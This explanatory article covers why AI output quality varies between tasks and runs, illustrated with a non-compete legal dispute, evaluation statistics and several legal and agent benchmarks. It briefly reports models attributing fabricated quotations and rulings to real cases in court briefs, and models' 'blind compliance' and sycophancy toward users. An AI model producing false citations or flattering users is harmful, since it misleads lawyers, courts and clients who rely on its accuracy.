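# Why the quality of AI output varies by type of task, and what the variation says about reliability

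## What it means for the quality of AI output to vary

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. People use them to explain things, look things up and write documents, with uneven results. A model may do one kind of work well and another badly, and the quality may also change when it repeats the same task a minute later. Researchers study this variation by giving models many tasks, often repeatedly, and comparing the scores. Law is a useful field for this research because one ordinary dispute requires several quite different kinds of work.

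### One dispute, three requests

In a hypothetical case, a sales manager leaves a medical-device company for a competitor. Her old contract has a non-compete clause that bars her from working for a rival for a year after leaving, and the company threatens to sue. Her lawyer asks the same AI model to explain the law on such clauses, find the precedents that control the case, and draft a reply to the company.

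A good explanation of non-compete clauses covers both the general idea and how the law varies by state. The law firm Hughes Hubbard advises American employers to tailor these clauses narrowly to a legitimate business interest, but how far a clause binds depends on the state. According to another firm, Husch Blackwell, California and Minnesota are among the states that ban most non-competes, others enforce them with significant restrictions, and Florida and Kansas presume certain ones enforceable for a period. An explanation can therefore be wrong because it presents one state's rule as the rule everywhere. It can also be out of date. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, issued a nationwide rule against non-competes. The commission later moved to stop defending the rule in court (Wise, 2025, *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*), and the rule no longer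 stands. A model that learned mostly from older text may describe a national ban that does not exist.

The request for precedents is stricter. A precedent is an earlier court decision, and it controls a case when the court hearing that case has to follow it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) says a system needs to know more about a source than whether it is on topic. It also needs to know whether the source is a court decision or commentary, whether it binds the court or only persuades, whether a later court has overruled it, and whether the useful passage is part of what the court decided or a remark in passing. A well-reasoned decision about sales managers doesn't meet the request if it comes from the wrong state, because the court doesn't have to follow it.

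A fabricated citation is worse than a wrong precedent. It refers to a case that does not exist, or attributes to a real case words or a ruling that it does not contain. The first high-profile American example, in 2023, was a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot. The brief before her court had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that a decision had reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. The National Law Review describes a California employment appeal in which 21 of 23 citations included material that was not in the cited cases. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports more than 225 such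 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the briefs whose citations were accurate.

The letter has to get the facts and the contract right, support the client's position, and include everything that matters. Sun and colleagues note that generated legal text can omit clauses or alter obligations. Here the AI might change the one-year restriction to two years, or concede in a friendly sentence that the manager took a customer list with her. The letter can be unusable even if every paragraph reads well. An explanation with one weak sentence usually still helps its reader, a difference that matters later for scoring.

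### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process is called sampling. Suppose the text so far reads "A court would probably find this clause" and the model gives "unenforceable" a probability of 60%, "enforceable" 30% and "overbroad" 10%. About three attempts in ten will continue with "enforceable", the opposite of the most likely conclusion, and the rest of the text will build on that word.

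A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the three probabilities above become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero the software always takes the most probable token.

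Even at a temperature of zero, a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point to the hardware. The chips do many calculations in parallel and process requests in batches, which can change the order in which rounded numbers are added, and that order slightly affects the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls lowering the temperature a brittle remedy because it works only for exactly the same model.

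Most legal AI products combine a model with other software. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question, so the model has real cases to work from. But a search for relevant text does not establish that a case is binding or still valid, and a model can misstate a case even when it has the text. A scaffold is the wider software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions, and lets it work through a job in many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of such a system measures the model and the scaffold together. The same model could do badly at finding precedents in one product and respectably in another.

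### How researchers score the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A run is one attempt at one task. A simple program can grade some answers, for example by looking up whether a cited case exists. A letter needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "gives the correct length of the restriction" and "does not admit any breach". The two common ways to score with a rubric can give very different results. If the grader averages the criteria, a letter that meets nine out of ten scores 90. The same letter scores zero under all-pass scoring, which counts a task as done only if the answer meets every criterion.

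Lawyers can apply the rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automated judge, a second language model that scores the answer against the rubric. Anthropic notes that such a judge may itself give different scores on different occasions and has to be calibrated against human experts.

The mean of a set of scores is their ordinary average, and the standard deviation is roughly their typical distance from it. If one model's five drafts of the letter all score 70, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 0. If another model's drafts score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the mean is also 70 but the standard deviation is about 14. Researchers also use the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Variances from independent sources add up, so researchers can calculate each source's share of the total.

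### Five sources of difference

Scores can differ between task families, between tasks in one family, between wordings of one task, between runs, and between graders.

A task family is a group of tasks of one kind. The three families in the non-compete dispute are explaining, searching for precedents and drafting. If the model averages 85 on explanations and 55 on precedents, that is a difference between families, but it needs careful interpretation because the two tasks are scored by different standards. Sun and colleagues hold that scores from different legal tasks are directly comparable only when the experimental conditions match and the tasks share features such as the openness of the question and the form of the answer. A strict rubric for letters and a lenient one for explanations would produce a gap even if the model did both equally well.

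The popular name for unevenness between tasks is the jagged frontier. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term after an experiment with management consultants. It refers to the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that look equally hard to a person but that AI does badly. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence" as a term of his own. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026). In practice, professionals get no obvious signal about which side of the boundary a task is on, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The term covers differences between tasks, not whether a model gives the same answer twice.

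Difficulty also varies among tasks of the same type. Finding the controlling precedent is easier in a state whose highest court has ruled directly on sales staff than in one with two old, conflicting decisions. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model versions, mostly from 2025 or earlier, on 155 scientific questions and counted the distinct, coherent ideas each produced per question. The stronger models' counts varied more, with many ideas on some questions and few on others, while the weak models produced few on every question. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the count has no upper limit and a model that averages three ideas has little room to vary. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that models improve evenly. Uneven results can also come from flaws in the tasks. When a leading model fails a task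 on every one of many runs, Anthropic's engineers suspect a broken task before they suspect the model.

Quality can also vary with the wording of a request. "Is this clause enforceable?" and "Can they stop her from taking the job?" ask for the same thing here, and a lawyer would give the same advice, but a model may not. Haase and colleagues measured the effect of prompts, the instructions a user gives, by asking 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many there were. The 36% doesn't measure only sensitivity to harmless rewording, because just four of the ten prompts were minor changes such as a paraphrase or some typing errors. Others gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas, which should affect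 the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, isolate the unwanted effect by rephrasing a request without changing its meaning and checking how much of the original accuracy remains.

Output varies between runs even when the request stays the same. The lawyer asks for the letter five times in identical words; four drafts are sound and one gets the length of the restriction wrong. In the plastic-bottle experiment, repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. Much of the research on prompts has used a single run per prompt, which cannot separate this variation from the effect of the prompt. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that variation between runs on a set of chat questions fell as models became more capable. Together with the results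 of Mathur and colleagues, this suggests that a stronger model can be more consistent from run to run but more uneven from question to question, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

Finally, two graders can read the same letter and disagree. Unlike the other differences, this one does not come from the letter itself. One partner in the law firm might give it 80 for its firm tone and another 60 for the same reason. Automated judges also disagree. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judge models scoring the same answer was two to four times that of one judge scoring the answer repeatedly. The judges differed consistently in their standards. On faithfulness to the source material, one averaged 0.898 and another 0.823. In an analysis of 141 safety test items, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts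 Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance to the panel of three judges and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. Adding test questions averages out luck on individual questions, but it does not correct a judge that consistently scores five points too high.

### Which differences are a sign of unreliability?

Two models can each find the right precedent half the time but differ in how consistent they are. A stable model might get every question about federal courts right on every run and every question about state courts wrong on every run. An erratic model would have an even chance of being right each time it answered any question. Wang splits total variance into a part between questions and a part between repeated answers to the same question. The stable model's variance is entirely between questions, while the erratic model's is entirely between repeated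 answers. Rabanser and colleagues criticize accuracy as a measure because it gives both kinds of model the same score. They take from aviation and nuclear engineering the view that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably.

The lawyer could use the stable model for federal questions and do the state research herself, but only if she knows that state questions are where it fails. If she checks one of its wrong answers by asking again, she gets the same wrong case and may take the agreement for confirmation. The erratic model would quite possibly have given different answers, which would have alerted her to the problem. Judging reliability therefore takes more than knowing how much scores vary and which of the five sources is responsible. We also need to know which of these differences, when large, are signs of an unreliable system and which only show that some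 tasks are harder than others or that the graders disagree.

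## How to measure spread as well as the average

Suppose a law firm tests two AI systems repeatedly on the same ten questions about precedents. System A always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong. System B has an 80% chance of getting any given question right on each attempt. Both average 80%, but System B is less consistent.

Running the test twice would nearly always distinguish System A from System B. System A would repeat its results exactly. System B has a 68% chance of getting the same result twice on one question (0.8² for two passes plus 0.2² for two failures), but only about a 2% chance of doing so on all ten questions. Yet *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) says that many benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to work through a job in several steps) report a single run.

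### Dividing the variance in two

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, both systems have a mean of 0.8 and a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The law of total variance splits that figure into two parts:

total variance = variance between the tasks' averages + average variance between runs of the same task

For system A, eight tasks average 1 and two average 0. These averages lie 0.2 above the mean and 0.8 below it, so the variance between tasks is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Runs of the same task never differ, so the variance between runs is zero. For system B, every task averages 0.8, so the variance between tasks is zero, and each task has a variance of 0.16 between runs. Most real systems fall in between. A system that always passes six tasks and passes the other four half the time also averages 0.8, with a variance of 0.06 between tasks and 0.10 between runs.

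With pass/fail scores, the total variance follows from the average, so publishing it adds nothing. The useful information is how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between repeated answers to the same question. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, and found about the same total noise at a temperature of 0.2 as at 0.8. Most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2, and from repeated answers at 0.8.

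Statisticians call the between-task share of the variance the intraclass correlation. It is 1 for system A and 0 for system B. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing it next to accuracy, and give the example of two agents that both score 73% but have intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. They describe the second as unpredictable, but the figure also falls when the tasks are about equally hard. A system that passes every task 99% of the time has an intraclass correlation of 0, the same as system B. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend publishing the variance between runs, which is about 0.01 for the near-perfect system and 0.16 for B.

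*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same statistic to measure how much of the variance lies between configurations of an agent, such as different models or scaffolds. If researchers pool raw scores from easy and hard tasks, differences in difficulty look like differences between configurations. Subtracting each task's mean before pooling corrects for this.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

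Users often care less about variance than about whether a system succeeds over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a system passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers calculate both for each task and then average over the tasks.

With four runs, system A scores 80% on both pass@4 and pass^4, because eight tasks contribute 1 and two contribute 0. System B has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or 41%. To calculate pass^4, the fourth power has to be taken for each task before averaging. Raising A's overall average of 0.8 to the fourth power would wrongly give it 41%, the same score as B.

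Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result, such as a program that passes its tests. The lawyer in the non-compete dispute could ask system B for the controlling precedent four times and almost certainly receive it at least once, but she would still have to work out which answer was right. Pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to Yao and colleagues (2024), suits a system whose answers go to clients unchecked.

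Outcome consistency scores, from 0 to 1, how uniformly a system succeeds or fails across repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues take each task's success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results. A task the system always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0. System A therefore scores 1, and system B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between runs of a task, the score is 1 minus four times the average variance.

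| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Variance between tasks | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between runs | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Too few runs make outcome consistency look better than it is. With one run per task, every observed success rate is 0 or 1, so every system gets a perfect score. With five runs, system B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. Scores from experiments with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable without a correction.

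### Four traps

The average limits how widely scores can spread. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above the square root of m(100 − m), which they reach when every score is either 0 or 100. This limit is 50 points at an average of 50, 40 at an average of 80, and 14 at an average of 98. A model that improves from 80 to 98 must look fairly steady, because its scores have little room to vary. A buyer may not care why the model is steady, but a researcher who wants to know whether models have become more consistent, and not just better, should compare systems with similar averages or divide each standard deviation by its limit.

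Outcome consistency has the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues present their reliability measures as independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it. Its lowest possible value is 0.36 at an average accuracy of 80% and 0.92 at 98%. System B's score of 0.36 therefore means it is as erratic as a system averaging 80% can be.

A small test also gives a poor estimate of spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from ten tasks runs from about 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. If the estimate is 12 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 22. With 100 tasks, the interval narrows to between 0.88 and 1.16 times the estimate. If two systems each take ten separate tasks, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other before chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

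The usual error bars for an average score rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that these error bars are unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where they usually understate the uncertainty by a wide margin. In the extreme case where a system passes ten tasks out of ten, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, although a system with a true success rate of 70% would do equally well about 3% of the time.

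Repeating the same ten tasks doesn't always make the average more precise. Suppose the firm runs each system ten times, for 100 results per system. A formula that treats all 100 as independent gives the average a standard error of 4 points, which is right for system B. For system A, the repeats add no new information, so the standard error is still about 13 points, the same as after one run. Mustahsan and colleagues give this simple formula and a better one, which divides the between-task variance by the number of tasks and the between-run variance by the total number of runs.

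Whether A's 13 points matter depends on what the firm wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A's accuracy on these ten questions is exactly 80%, but that figure is only an estimate, based on ten examples, of its accuracy on the next hundred questions clients bring.

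Graders also add to the spread of scores. If an automated judge's random errors are independent of quality, the variance of the scores is the variance in quality plus the variance of the errors, as *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes for AI-written summaries. For example, if the quality of a model's letters has a standard deviation of 6 points and the judge's errors have one of 8, the scores will have a standard deviation of 10, because 36 + 64 = 100. Nearly two thirds of the variance will come from the judge. Researchers can estimate the variance of the judge's errors by having it score the same letter several times, and then subtract that variance from the total. But this removes only random error. If a strict judge marks half the letters and a lenient judge marks the rest, the difference between the judges will still look like variation in the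 letters.

Changing the scoring method can reverse a finding. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored more than 60,000 answers. Using a keyword search instead of an automated judge to recognise refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

All-pass scoring, which credits a response only if it meets every criterion, magnifies the effect of small lapses. Suppose a rubric for a letter has 30 criteria, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all 30 in 21% of its letters (0.95³⁰). If it improves to 99% per criterion, that share rises to 74%. The scoring rule also changes the apparent spread. At 95% per criterion, the share of criteria met has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across letters, while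 the all-pass score has a standard deviation of about 41.

Lapses in real documents are rarely independent. If they all fell in the same few letters, 95% of the letters would be perfect. At the other extreme, a model that always misses the same one of the 30 criteria averages 97% but gets an all-pass score of zero on every run. Its performance is stable, and one extra instruction might fix the problem. Readers need the results for each criterion to tell these cases apart. All-pass scoring can still be appropriate, since one false concession can ruin a letter to the other side. But work with an all-pass score of 21% may be nearly right every time.

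### Generalizability theory

Dividing the variance between tasks and runs leaves out other sources, such as scaffolds and graders. Generalizability theory extends the method to as many sources as the data can separate. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the question, the examiner and the day. Classical test theory puts everything except the pupil into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a variance for each source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. AI researchers also use "generalizability" in a different sense, to mean an agent's ability to perform well on tasks unlike those in its training, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues do in *Generalizability of Large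 Language Model-Based Agents* (2025).

An analyst must first choose what to rank, because the same variation can be useful information for one purpose and error for another. A firm choosing a finished product wants to know how well a model works in that product's scaffold, but a researcher comparing the models themselves has to treat a lucky match between model and scaffold as error. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rankings across several benchmarks. It counts a model's unusual advantage on one benchmark as error because the model's rank would change on another.

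If a hard task lowers every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same. Statisticians call this a main effect. An interaction is an effect that depends on the combination of factors, such as model and scaffold, and it can change the ranking. In Gringras's experiment, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. But one scaffold, which splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the replies, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same scaffold raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points on the same questions.

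When every model takes the same *t* tasks through the same *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(remainder)/(*t* × *s*))

where V stands for variance. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the ranking would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

V(model) is the signal, the variance between models after averaging over all the tasks and scaffolds of interest. It shrinks when the models are about equally good, so a test that reliably ranks models of mixed quality can rank similarly good models poorly. V(model × task) is the variance from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and its effect averages out as the number of tasks grows. V(model × scaffold) is the variance from models being better suited to particular scaffolds, and only more scaffolds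 reduce its effect. The remainder contains variation specific to one model on one task in one scaffold, along with all the run-to-run variation if each combination ran only once.

Suppose the four variances are 4, 10, 4 and 40, and a benchmark has 50 tasks and two scaffolds. The reliability is 4/(4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.4), or 0.61. Doubling the number of tasks raises it to 0.63. Doubling the number of scaffolds instead takes the same number of runs but raises it to 0.74. With two scaffolds, even unlimited tasks could not bring it above 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

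Calculations like these, which predict a test's reliability before anyone runs it, are called decision studies. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses one to work out whether an audit of the brands that AI models recommend needs more runs, more models or both.

### Rankings of agents

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applied the theory to a large collection of agent tests. Its main data are 29,923 pass/fail results from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a Princeton University group. The results cover 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting a model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models. Many combinations are missing. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and only nine models were run on all nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances with a statistical model that handles incomplete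 data and uses the shared models and scaffolds to link the benchmarks.

Rankings of fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, based on the same scores, had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. The reliabilities differ because the scaffold's effects count as signal when ranking systems, while a model's fit with particular scaffolds counts as error when ranking models.

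| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing published results | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | data analysis | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | customer service | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
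| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixing software | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | competitive programming | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | multi-step questions | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | everyday web research | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | using live websites | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor predictor of how reliably it ranks models. CORE-Bench Hard, with 45 tasks, is the most reliable, and Online-Mind2Web, with 300, is the least. Adding many more tasks of the same kind would not help much. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, on the airline benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web. The main limit on the reliability of these rankings is the small number of scaffolds.

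Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold would match the ranking under another, given the same tasks. The estimates run from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because there were so few scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Hardy and colleagues did find an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the match between task and scaffold than on the match between task and model. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, so the uneven performance users see across tasks comes partly from the software around the model.

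Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks improved the projected reliability of a model ranking much more than adding tasks to one. For the same total number of tasks, it rose from about 0.44 with a single benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. A model's unusual strength on one benchmark averages out over nine, just as its strength on one task averages out over many. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

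Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled estimates against results from four other agent benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the pooled estimates agreed with the outside rankings at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. The pooled estimates agreed more closely on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive. The gain from pooling also depends on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best, lowered reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark.

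A reliable ranking doesn't make the scores reliable. If a hard set of tasks lowers two systems' scores equally, a firm can still tell which system is better, but a good system might miss the firm's 80% accuracy requirement. For absolute scores, the formula's denominator therefore also has to include the variance in task difficulty and the general effects of scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. They concluded that these data could not support reliable absolute scores for models.

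The high figures for fixed systems are also easy to misread. Almost every combination of model, scaffold and task ran only once, so the study could not measure run-to-run variation separately. A ranking can also be reliable even when the systems in it are erratic. Over several hundred tasks, system B would almost always outrank a system with a 50% chance on every task, yet nobody could predict whether either would get the next question right.

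Estimates of reliability can be very uncertain. Gringras used six models and four safety benchmarks to estimate the reliability of a combined safety score, and got 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The score could be anything from useless to very good, and Gringras advises against basing a decision to release a model on it.

### What a score report should contain

A report should first state the exact version of the model, its settings and its scaffold, and whether the claim concerns this whole system or the model inside it. It should say whether readers can rely on the scores or only on the ranking. It should also describe the tasks, the number of runs of each, and the scoring method, including who or what graded the outputs and how often graders disagreed about the same output.

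A report should give the average along with separate figures for variation between tasks and between runs. If the tasks belong to several families, each family needs its own average, since the overall average changes with the mix of families. The report should include pass^k when people will use the system without checking every answer. For work graded with a rubric, readers need both the all-pass score and the share of criteria met.

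Error bars should be labelled with what they cover, which can be variation between runs, between tasks or both. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, for using error bars that cover only variation between runs. Such bars would have zero width for system A, even though its score on the next ten questions might be very different.

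A comparison of two systems should give both the same tasks and analyze the difference in their scores on each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for language models. Wang shows how large the benefit can be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, comparing overall averages can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem, with each model's score averaged over repeated answers, lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

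The most useful addition to a report is a table showing the result of every run on every task. Readers can use it to calculate any of the measures described here, even those the report left out, and to see which tasks the system fails every time.

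## Tests that give the same systems several kinds of task

If one study scores a model at 85 for explaining the law and another scores a different model at 55 for drafting, the gap could come from the tasks, the models or the graders. A study that gives the same models both kinds of task rules out the models as the cause, and using one grader throughout removes many of the differences in grading. This design therefore gives the best evidence of how quality varies between tasks.

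Scores on different kinds of task aren't fully comparable even when the same systems do all of them, because rubrics differ in strictness and explanations and drafts have no common unit of difficulty. If researchers choose simple questions and hard drafting tasks, every model will look worse at drafting, and a different choice could reverse the result.

Some comparisons are less affected by differences in how hard tasks are or how strictly they are marked. Suppose one model scores 5 points lower on drafts than on explanations and another scores 20 points lower, on the same tasks and with the same judge. The difficulty of the drafts can't easily explain the 15-point difference between the models, because both faced it. Human results also help. If lawyers do equally well on two tasks but models do worse on one, that task is probably not just harder or more strictly marked.

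### Consultation, analysis and drafting in Chinese law

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, has the fullest published scores by task family. It tested 24 models on 850 questions based on real cases: 60 consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 documents to draft. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each question, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, itself one of the 24 models, judged the answers.

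In the consultations, a client tells a vague or emotional story that leaves out important facts, and the rubric gives credit for follow-up questions that would uncover them. A client may say he was "scammed" when the offence is illegal fundraising. In the case analyses, the facts are mostly clear, and the model has to reach a conclusion, state the relevant facts, reason from the law and cite the statutes. For the drafts, the model has to turn a disorganised account, full of irrelevant details and unreasonable demands, into a formal document for a plaintiff or a defendant.

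| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.8 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 27.8 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 17.9 |
| Average of all 24 models | 62.5 | 60.5 | 51.4 |

Drafting was the weakest task family for 19 of the 24 models. That count overstates the evidence that models are worse at drafting, because all 24 faced the same 40 drafting questions. If those questions happened to be unusually hard, every model would score lower on drafting.

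Models differed in which tasks they did better. GPT-5 scored almost 6 points higher on drafting than on case analysis, while Qwen3-Max scored almost 14 points lower on drafting. The gap between a model's best and worst task families ranged from 3 to 35 points, with a median of 14. Of the variance among the 72 scores (24 models in three families), 63% is attributable to some models being better overall and 18% to some families having lower scores across models. The remaining 19% comes from particular models being unusually good or bad at particular families, along with random noise. Ernie, which scored very low on consultation, accounts for more than two fifths of that 19%.

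Scores can differ more within a family of tasks than between families. In the case analyses, the models averaged 84% for stating the facts, 64% for the conclusion, 56% for the reasoning and 38% for the statutes. This order was the same for all 24 models. The question supplies the facts, but the model has to recall the right statute, so an answer can be strong on the facts and weak on the statutes. A lawyer who judged such an answer by its account of the facts would trust its citations far too much.

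Scores for the drafts also varied by side, averaging 58% for defendants and 45% for plaintiffs. Only one model did better for plaintiffs. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to "blind compliance". Models tended to draft the lawsuit the client asked for, even when the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court. Someone drafting a defence has fewer chances to make that mistake, because the plaintiff has already chosen the claim and the court.

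The judge, Gemini, is a weak point in the comparison between families. In a pilot study, the correlation between its scores and those of human experts was 0.86 for consultations, 0.81 for case analyses and about 0.72 for drafts, the family where the models scored worst. Correlation also can't show whether Gemini is too strict, because it would stay the same if Gemini took ten points off every draft.

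The scores for GPT-5.2, which ranks first overall, also contain an error. For the other 23 models, the drafting score is the average of the plaintiff and defendant scores. GPT-5.2's two scores are 58.3 and 63.4, which average 60.8, but its published drafting score is 68.6. If the plaintiff and defendant scores are right, drafting is GPT-5.2's weakest family as well, and GPT-5 should rank first.

The overall ranking also depends on the weights. In the total, consultation, analysis and drafting have weights of 2, 5 and 3. Shi and colleagues say these reflect the number of questions in each family, but the counts are 60, 750 and 40. Weighting by those counts would put Claude Opus 4.5 first, because it has the highest score for case analysis.

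### Examination questions against consultations

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on two other types of Chinese legal questions: 473 consultation questions, most of them from real user queries, and 176 examination-style questions written by legal experts. A Qwen model judged whether each answer met each criterion, and a formula turned these judgments into a percentage of the available points. The Qwen model agreed with human experts on 79% of the individual criteria.

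Fourteen of the 18 models did better on the examination questions. Four specialised legal models scored below 25% on both examinations and consultations. The remaining models averaged 72% on examinations and 65% on consultations. Only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did better on consultations, each by about 3 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that examinations suit models' legal knowledge and structured reasoning, while consultations involve longer and more varied accounts from users. The point about length conflicts with their own data, in which the examination questions are about a quarter longer on average. Variety may still matter, and so may the scoring. Accuracy and reasoning make up 78% of the criteria for examinations and 64% for consultations, while completeness, ethics and safety make up 5% and 18% respectively. An answer that gets the law right but omits a warning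 therefore tends to lose more marks in a consultation.

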